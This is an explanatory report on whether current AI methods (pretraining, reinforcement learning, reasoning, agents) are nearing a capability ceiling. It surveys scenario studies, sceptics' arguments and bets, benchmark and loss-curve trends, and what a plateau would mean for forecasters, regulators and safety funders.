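# The value of accurate beliefs about the limits of current AI methods, for forecasting and governance

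## What a ceiling is and who has to decide something because of it

An architectural ceiling is a level of ability that artificial intelligence (AI) systems built with current methods cannot pass, however much computing power and data developers use. Researchers disagree about whether there is one, and those who think there is disagree about how high it is. Governments, research funders and professional forecasters cannot wait for them to settle it, because much of what they do this year depends on a guess about what AI will be able to do in five years. Policymakers ask about this often enough that *Beyond the AI hype*, an FAQ from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes the question "Is AI hitting fundamental limits or will new methods unlock the next leap?"

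### How current methods work

Nearly all leading AI systems are built in the same way. Developers pretrain a large transformer, a type of neural network, on text and other data, train it further by reinforcement learning, and give it computing time to reason when someone uses it. In this report, "current methods" means all of these together.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of on rules written by a programmer. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and the weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm measures the network's errors and reduces them by adjusting the weights. Transformers add attention, a mechanism that identifies which words in a passage matter most to the meaning of the others.

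Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next piece of a text, across billions or trillions of examples. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) offers an explanation of why learning to predict text produces something like competence. Language has regularities, from grammar and style up to patterns of reasoning, and a network that predicts well has learned many of them. It learns ways of transforming sentences as well as the sentences themselves, so it can produce text that appears nowhere in its data. This also makes it prone to error, because far fewer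 transformations preserve truth than preserve fluency. For example, changing the name in a sentence about somebody's career leaves the sentence just as fluent but quite likely false.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever led to outputs that score well. Human judges can supply the score, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the answer, so developers can run enormous numbers of attempts with no person involved. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes this as a notable departure because the target is now a correct answer rather than a good imitation of human text. It adds that the gains seem to carry over to other subjects less well than gains from pretraining do. When the paper was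 written, it was still unclear how well the approach would work in fields like strategic planning, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

Since 2024 developers have also let models use more computing power to produce each answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, and more computing time tends to improve results on hard problems in mathematics and science. Adding software for memory, web browsing and other tools turns the model into an agent, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

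Scaling means training models with more parameters, data and computing power. When a developer multiplies training compute by ten, performance improves by an amount that researchers can estimate beforehand. This relationship, called a "scaling law", has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres partly because of it. But Bengio and colleagues call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The laws describe what has happened so far, and they concern technical measures such as the loss, which are quite different from what customers pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved in line with the scaling laws. Ability could therefore reach a ceiling even while the loss keeps falling smoothly, though a disappointing product is poor evidence that it has.

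### Ceilings, plateaus and new paradigms

People use the word "ceiling" loosely. Bengio and colleagues write that a sharp cut in investment would create a potential ceiling on progress. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a "capability ceiling" that models could reach if they work mainly by memorising and interpolating, as some experts argue and others dispute. Cost-effective progress beyond that ceiling would need more flexible reasoning. Enough money might in principle raise either ceiling, whereas an architectural ceiling in the strict sense is a limit that no amount of spending can raise.

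A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress to near zero. A ceiling is one possible cause. A slowdown that still leaves steady gains is not a plateau, though headlines often treat it as one. A new paradigm is a method different enough from current methods to escape their ceiling. What counts as a new paradigm changes as current methods change. Someone who in 2022 took "current methods" to mean pretraining alone could fairly have counted today's reasoning models as a new paradigm, but by 2026 building such models is standard practice among developers.

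A technology can keep improving after one method reaches its ceiling, and it can also plateau without reaching a ceiling. Both happened with passenger aircraft. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, which limited propeller aircraft, but passengers went on flying faster because jets took over. Around 1960, speeds levelled off at about 500 knots, although engineers could still build faster aircraft. Concorde later flew at twice the speed of sound, but it cost too much to run for the rest of the industry to follow.

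The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes an AI version of the second case. In two of its five futures, progress slows after 2028. In "Slow Burn", the causes are scarce computing power, thin data for specialised work, and the limits of current architectures. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and computing power runs short. The descriptions of what AI can do in 2030 are nearly identical, so someone who watched only the capability charts could not tell which future they were in. The prospects differ, however. In Open Frontier, chip supplies can recover, and the old methods could then resume their progress. In Slow Burn, transformative abilities need fundamentally new architectures, and nobody can plan when those will be discovered.

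### Three people with a decision to make

A forecaster has to publish a timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary so much that a date means little without its author's definition. A plateau would move much of the forecaster's probability to later years and make the rest of the timeline depend on when somebody finds a new paradigm.

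A regulator has to decide when to act and what should trigger action. A common trigger is a compute threshold, which imposes legal duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues say regulators face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A plateau would ease the dilemma because regulators would have time to gather evidence about existing models, and that evidence would stay relevant.

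The third is a funder of safety research, who decides which projects to pay for and in what order, usually years before the results come in. A plateau would keep work on today's transformers useful for longer and give slow projects time to finish.

None of this is a reason for any of them to relax, because the extra time helps only if someone uses it. The Government Office for Science points out that slower progress could make a sudden breakthrough later more likely to surprise institutions. A new architecture might also make some of the funder's accumulated research and the regulator's evidence obsolete.

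How much any of the three should spend to find out whether a plateau is coming depends on the value of information, which is how much better they can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a fact before making it. If a regulator would require companies to report serious accidents whether or not a plateau is coming, finding out has no value for that decision. It could be very valuable to a regulator who is choosing between a rule this year and a rule in 2030.

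### What the official assessments leave open

As of December 2026, AI is still improving quickly. The strongest systems work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Over a billion people use AI. In July, the United Nations panel found that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", but it also warned of a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data.

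Official assessments nevertheless include a plateau among the possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues set out four paths to 2030, which they developed with the OECD team.

| Path | What AI can do in 2030 | How it comes about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with substantial human support | Diminishing returns, too little computing power, a fall in investment, or no major algorithmic advance | Passenger aircraft speed |
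| Progress slows | Well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days, as a useful assistant | Existing methods still deliver, but less than before, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs, stronger reasoning, new algorithms | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
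| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | Scaling plus breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Only some of the causes in the first row, "progress stalls", involve architecture, and in its historical parallel, aircraft, cost caused the stall. The row therefore isn't official support for a ceiling. The parallel in the last row is imperfect, because DNA sequencing sped up through new sequencing paradigms, whereas the accelerating path for AI assumes continued gains from existing ones.

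Hobbs and colleagues also assign no probabilities to the four paths in the list. They call all four plausible because the evidence did not allow them to discount any, and their evidence on capabilities ends in October 2025. In the stall they described, abilities stay at about the level of 2025, and AI has since passed that level. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that the best agents complete about half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. That length was about two and a half hours in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and 12 hours by February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. AI could still reach a plateau before 2030, but at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

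British planners seem to have drawn that conclusion already. Even at the lowest capability setting in their June 2026 scenarios, AI systems are substantially more capable than those available at the time, so none of the five scenarios includes a true plateau. However, the planners left estimates of likelihood out of scope, and omitting a plateau does not show that one cannot happen.

Planners who cannot rank the paths can still look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well whether or not progress stops. The Government Office for Science recommends doing this with a stress test. A policy team checks its plan against each scenario, asking where the plan fails and who would lose out. It then looks for adaptations that recur across scenarios and separates those it can make now from those that depend on other people. The method does not require a forecast, but its results depend on which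 scenarios are in the set. A team that used only the five British scenarios would never test its plan against a complete halt in progress.

### The ceiling, the belief and the act

People arguing about the limits of AI tend to mix up three questions: whether there is a ceiling, what people believe about it, and what they do because of that belief.

Beliefs about a technology's ceiling don't change the ceiling, but they can change how far the technology progresses. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Nobody will pay that without expecting a return. If investors became convinced that current methods were nearly exhausted and withdrew their money, progress could stop far below any ceiling, and the slump would seem to prove them right. Optimism can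 also mislead people, because while spending grows several-fold a year, they may not notice that each further gain costs more than the last.

People who agree about the limits of AI methods can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two regulators both expect a plateau. The first decides that rules can wait, since they expect nothing much worse than today's systems soon. The second starts drafting a law right away, because they think the technology will finally be stable enough to regulate well. They agree on every technical point, but they disagree about how much harm existing systems already do and how hard it would be to repeal a bad rule.

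## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta as its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that large language models (LLMs) are a dead end for reaching superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026). An LLM is a transformer that developers pretrain mainly on text. A regulator who hears LeCun's claim still doesn't know which systems count as LLMs, what exactly they will fail to do, or what evidence would show that he was wrong.

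### Four claims inside one slogan

People who call LLMs a dead end may mean that the inputs will run out, that returns to scale are diminishing, that the models lack some particular ability, or that the method cannot reach the target even in principle. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The table lists a checkable version of each. The dates and numbers in it are only examples.

| Claim | A version that could be false | What would refute it |
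|---|---|---|
| Inputs run out | Developers will exhaust useful text by 2028, and models will then stop improving | Models keep improving after 2028 on other data, or on tasks that a computer can score |
| Returns diminish | The next tenfold increase in training compute will add less than half as much to a named test score as the last one did | The next increase adds as much as the last |
| An ability is missing | Before 2030, no system built with current methods will learn an unfamiliar office job over three months as well as a new employee | One system does it, in a trial that both sides agreed on |
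| The target is out of reach in principle | No system built with current methods will ever match people at nearly all cognitive work | One such system matches them |

A shortage of text or diminishing returns could cause a plateau, but neither is a limit of the architecture. The supply of good text written by people is finite, and companies are already reaching its limit, according to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*. But a shortage stops progress only if nothing can replace that text, so anyone who claims it will stop progress should name the substitutes they expect to fail.

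Claims about diminishing returns need even more care, because in one sense the scaling laws already imply them. Suppose the part of the pretraining loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−b), where C is computing power and b is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in C then removes about 11% of what remains. The first increase removes 10.9% of the original amount and the second only 9.7%, even though the law holds exactly. "Returns are diminishing" is therefore trivially true of the loss, and it becomes a forecast only when someone applies it to a task people care about and gives a number.

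Claims about a missing ability are the easiest to test, provided they are about behaviour. No result could refute the claim that "the model does not really understand causes". It is better to claim that a system allowed to experiment in an unfamiliar environment will fail to predict the effect of an action it has not tried. For physical understanding, the test could be whether a robot can do chores in a house it has never entered. Learning on the job is harder to test because people disagree about what counts as learning. Some would say a system has learned only if its weights have changed, while others would accept one that keeps good notes and does better work in its third month than in its first. Regulators should judge the system only by its work, as an employer would.

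One success refutes a claim of impossibility, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next, larger model might succeed. Supporters of such a claim therefore need an argument for why the method must fail, and LeCun has offered two.

### What the sceptics are claiming

LeCun's better-known argument compares text with sight. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes. That is fifty times as much as the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text that would take a person 170,000 years to read. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* (Economist Writing Every Day) gives another version, in which the optic nerve carries one megabyte per second and the child's total is about 10^14 bytes. The child's advantage is then mostly speed, with four years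 of looking compared to 400,000 years of reading. LeCun concludes that human-level intelligence will never come from "just training on text".

That may well be right, but it is a claim about text. Developers already pretrain on other data too, and the argument would not apply to a transformer that learned from enough video. But LeCun argued in June that data from cameras and sensors need a different approach because they are messier than language and harder to predict, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. They predict in an internal representation meant to leave out the noise in sensor data, as The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* describes.

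LeCun's other argument, which Financial Express paraphrases, is that errors accumulate as a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token carries an independent probability e of an error that the model cannot undo. An answer of n tokens has no such error with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being free of these errors, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent has become much less plausible. Reasoning models go back over their own steps, and agents now finish software tasks that take a person many hours.

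He also words the claim differently on different occasions. In March, The News International quoted him as saying that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In June, Observer reported him as saying that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported him as saying again that they will not get there. A funder would plan very differently for a path with slow returns than for one that never leads to human-level intelligence.

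On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. LeCun responded with a list of what is still missing, in a post that appears in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that no car can drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do untrained. He means competence in the physical world, and a proof in number theory has little bearing on that. He has not said that such competence is far off. In June he told the audience that world models might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year.

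Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has argued for longer than almost anyone that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lacks certain abilities. In 2012 he wrote that it had no way to represent causal relationships and no obvious way to draw logical inferences, a passage he quotes in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, from February 2026. His target is flexible, general intelligence that is as resourceful and reliable as a person's. He expects to see it in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network recognises patterns and conventional, rule-based software handles planning and reasoning.

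His best recent evidence is a Tufts University experiment that he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers tested a hybrid system and neural networks of a kind popular in robotics on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack under strict rules. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. This is a real advantage, but the experiment covered only one puzzle and particular networks, and it doesn't show whether a stronger network would close the gap.

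Marcus has since conceded a good deal about performance. He allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI's new mathematics system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", but could equally be a narrow trick that works only where a computer can check the answers. He called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He added that it depended on months of guidance from Alpöge, on the proof-checking software Lean, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus doubts that the method will carry over to other fields, because they have nothing like that library.

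Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the missing ability is learning from experience. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs imitate what people say, have no goals in the world, and do not learn from what happens after they act. He wants a system that learns continually, as every animal does, and he suggested that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding a human mind. His remedy is almost the opposite of Marcus's, which is to build in more structure. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods which exploit computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, and he expects agents that learn from experience to overtake LLMs for that reason. Both men think something is missing, but if either is right about the remedy, the other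 has probably misidentified what is missing.

François Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a model can know a great deal and still learn new skills poorly. As recently as January 2026, the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, said that leading models' reasoning "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". Chollet's own company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a search for short programs that solve a task.

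François Chollet has changed his mind in public at least twice. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test in December 2024, after the best score had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, he wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to be updated (reprinted in Willison, 2024). In September 2026 he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

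Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a much narrower claim in late 2024, when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Some commentators took this to mean that AI had hit a wall. The Centre for Future Generations objected, in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, that training after pretraining and longer reasoning were still producing gains. Sutskever also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", which implies that he expected further progress. In November 2025 he added a claim about a missing ability, telling Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

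### What happened to three dated claims

One of ARC Prize's claims failed within months. In early 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at first. That spring, the foundation's staff reviewed 160 attempts by two models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure, in which a model correctly identified what one action did but drew a false picture of the whole game from it. Before the launch, the staff had predicted that efficiency would still separate AI from people, because even if an AI finished a game, it would need far more moves than a person to figure it out.

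According to ARC Prize's published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. The prediction about efficiency failed in September. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and taken, for each level, the median number of moves among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The levels are games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its staff could therefore report the result and still deny that Astra is AGI, without changing any definitions.

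Marcus did better with a bet about 2025. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. A later review, *2025 in AI predictions*, rated Musk's prediction "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Marcus was right, but this is weak evidence for a ceiling, because someone who expected steady progress and AGI in 2030 would have taken the same side.

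His predictions for 2029 are still open. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, from May 2022, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in that year:

- follow a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in plain language
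- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose the bet if AI managed three of the tasks. His prediction about proofs looks the most likely to fail. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the Riemann proof, but success with one enormous proof doesn't show that AI can handle any proof that someone picks from a journal. His prediction about the kitchen looks the most likely to hold, for the reasons LeCun gives about robots. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. That is a natural reading of "general", but he added it two years after offering the bet, and it makes the bet harder for him to lose.

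### How a claim survives a result that should have ended it

People usually defend a claim about the limits of LLMs against a counterexample by no longer calling the successful system an LLM. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports an example that Marcus gave in a November 2026 interview. He said that AI companies have been wrapping their models in conventional software since late 2023, and that everybody does it but nobody wants to admit it. Engineers call this software a harness, and it turns a model into an agent. Marcus counts a model and its harness together as a neurosymbolic system, so every successful agent would support his position.

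Marcus has some grounds for this. He was calling for hybrids as early as March 2022, and harnesses can be large. The code of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, which the company accidentally published, ran to more than 500,000 lines, and university researchers estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop. But the number of lines is little evidence of where the ability comes from. In the expert systems of the 1980s, the rules contained the specialist's knowledge. In today's agents the model supplies the knowledge, as Infobae points out, and the harness carries out tasks without containing knowledge of the subject. Marcus also describes symbolic AI as just computer programming. Every neural network runs inside some ordinary program, so on that definition the claim that "neural networks alone will not be enough" cannot be false.

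While playing the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebraic shorthand that recorded the objects, the rules and its plans. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. His claim could mean that good reasoning uses symbols, which Astra supports, or that engineers would have to build the symbolic part themselves, which Astra counts against because the model came up with the notation on its own. Only the second, stronger claim would have given a forecaster in 2022 a reason to expect less from the methods companies were already using.

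Sceptics can also change their standard. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics list simple tasks that a model fails, the next model does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Its main example is Marcus's list from January 2020, which included adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. Optimists change their standard too. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that people who announce AGI have quietly redefined it as high benchmark scores or economic usefulness, instead of flexibility in unfamiliar situations. Their complaint has some basis. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September that AGI had arrived, and Marcus replied that Huang had given no definition.

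Even an honest test can produce two different scores if no one has defined the system being tested. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats only the lower score as supported by the benchmark. Chollet had already proposed a sensible rule in August, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. The rule excludes software that was built for the test or contains knowledge of the test's format, but allows general settings that every customer can use.

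The best model for settling the rest of the wording is a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Each task has a rough limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to the tasks is allowed, but using ten separate systems is not. A panel that both men accept will decide the result. When a mathematician objected that the task on proofs was badly framed, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, and required the AI to succeed on all 20. They rightly made this change while the outcome was still unknown. "Pulitzer-caliber"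 is still vague, so the panel will have to work out what it means.

Their bet would not settle whether current methods have a ceiling, though, because it covers AI of any kind. If LeCun's world models did eight of the tasks, Brundage would win even if the sceptics were right about transformers. A bet about a ceiling must also say which methods count. The simplest option is to count everything the leading developers were using on the day of the bet, including harnesses that meet Chollet's rule. The sceptic then names in advance the change that would make a later system a new paradigm, such as weights that keep changing while the system works, or a hand-written planner. The sceptic loses if a system without that change reaches the target.

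## Judging how likely a plateau is

By late 2026 most measures of AI progress were rising faster than they had two years earlier, which makes a plateau within the next year unlikely. These trends are much weaker evidence about 2030, because they would look almost the same whether or not a plateau was a few years away. A forecaster has to combine them with evidence about particular methods, and consider that the people with the best data also care what everyone else believes.

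### The trends

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. If the loss is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the actual next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

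*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

It isn't clear how long the steeper line will last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the drop is catching up, and the line will flatten when the backlog runs out. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, suspects that the shape of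 the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

The earlier, flat part of the curve is more useful for judging ceilings. As thezvi points out, the loss barely moved between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone who had seen only this curve in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was at its limit, but a few months later the loss was falling again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, gave another explanation, citing a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. An analyst quoted there estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and that a pretraining run on the old trend would have occupied around half of them for three months.

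Abilities also kept improving during the flat period, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

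| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but only the third-best score. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence of a plateau in ability.

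The record score on the original index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, rose 14 points in eleven months, from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 158.6 in early March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro). Over the next eight months it rose another 15 points, to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2), according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

METR's measure of task length uses a more intuitive unit, a human expert's time. Its three sets of software tasks range from those that take a person a second to those that take a full working day, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists task lengths of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR originally estimated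 that the length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time is nearer three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The latest scores are very uncertain, however. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR with little evidence of its upper limit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

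The index and the task lengths both rely on tasks that are well defined and easy to check, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used different kinds of task. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived and found it on several metrics, but not on one that it built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Progress could be slower in work that nobody trains for or measures, and these charts would not show it.

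### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

Suppose that ability y follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling K:

y = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt))

Early on, the 1 in the denominator has little effect, so y is close to the exponential E = (K/A)·e^(rt). Dividing y by E gives A·e^(−rt) / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), which equals 1 − y/K. So a technology at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential it first resembled, and one at 20% is 20% below.

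Most AI benchmarks are too noisy to detect a 5% shortfall from an exponential trend, and some would miss a far bigger one. For example, METR estimated the task length of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If task length were following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would already be at half the ceiling, and the exponential that matched the curve's early growth would have predicted 24 hours. The interval contains both numbers, so this measurement alone could not show whether task length will level off at 24 hours or keep doubling.

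A series of measurements gives more warning than a single one, but the warning would still be short. Going from 5% to 50% of the ceiling takes a little over four of the original doubling times. At three and a half months each, the shortfall would go from undetectable to obvious in about 15 months. The formula shows only that the early part of a logistic curve reveals little about its ceiling. Real progress may not follow such a curve. It could stop more abruptly, or a new paradigm could start another curve before the first one levels off.

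People also make the opposite mistake of reading a test's maximum score as a limit of AI. No score can exceed 100%, so progress on any benchmark that models master eventually flattens, as it now has on ARC-AGI-3.

Pretraining loss cannot fall to zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable even in principle. Nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as the loss nears its floor, and expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. That may be true, but it means a flattening loss curve would not be evidence against OpenAI's optimism, so forecasters should decide now what other measure would be.

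### Whether reinforcement learning is running out

The best quantitative case for an approaching slowdown is Ord's, from October 2025. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising it from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In the data for o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which is consistent with that estimate.

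Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies had found that this increase improves a model as much as letting it do about 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does for the same improvement, so a developer would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match one GPT generation.

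This hardly mattered at first, because reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs the same as pretraining, which xAI's Grok 4 seemed to reach in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. Since pretraining had stalled too, most further gains from computing power would have to come from longer reasoning, which companies pay for again with every answer.

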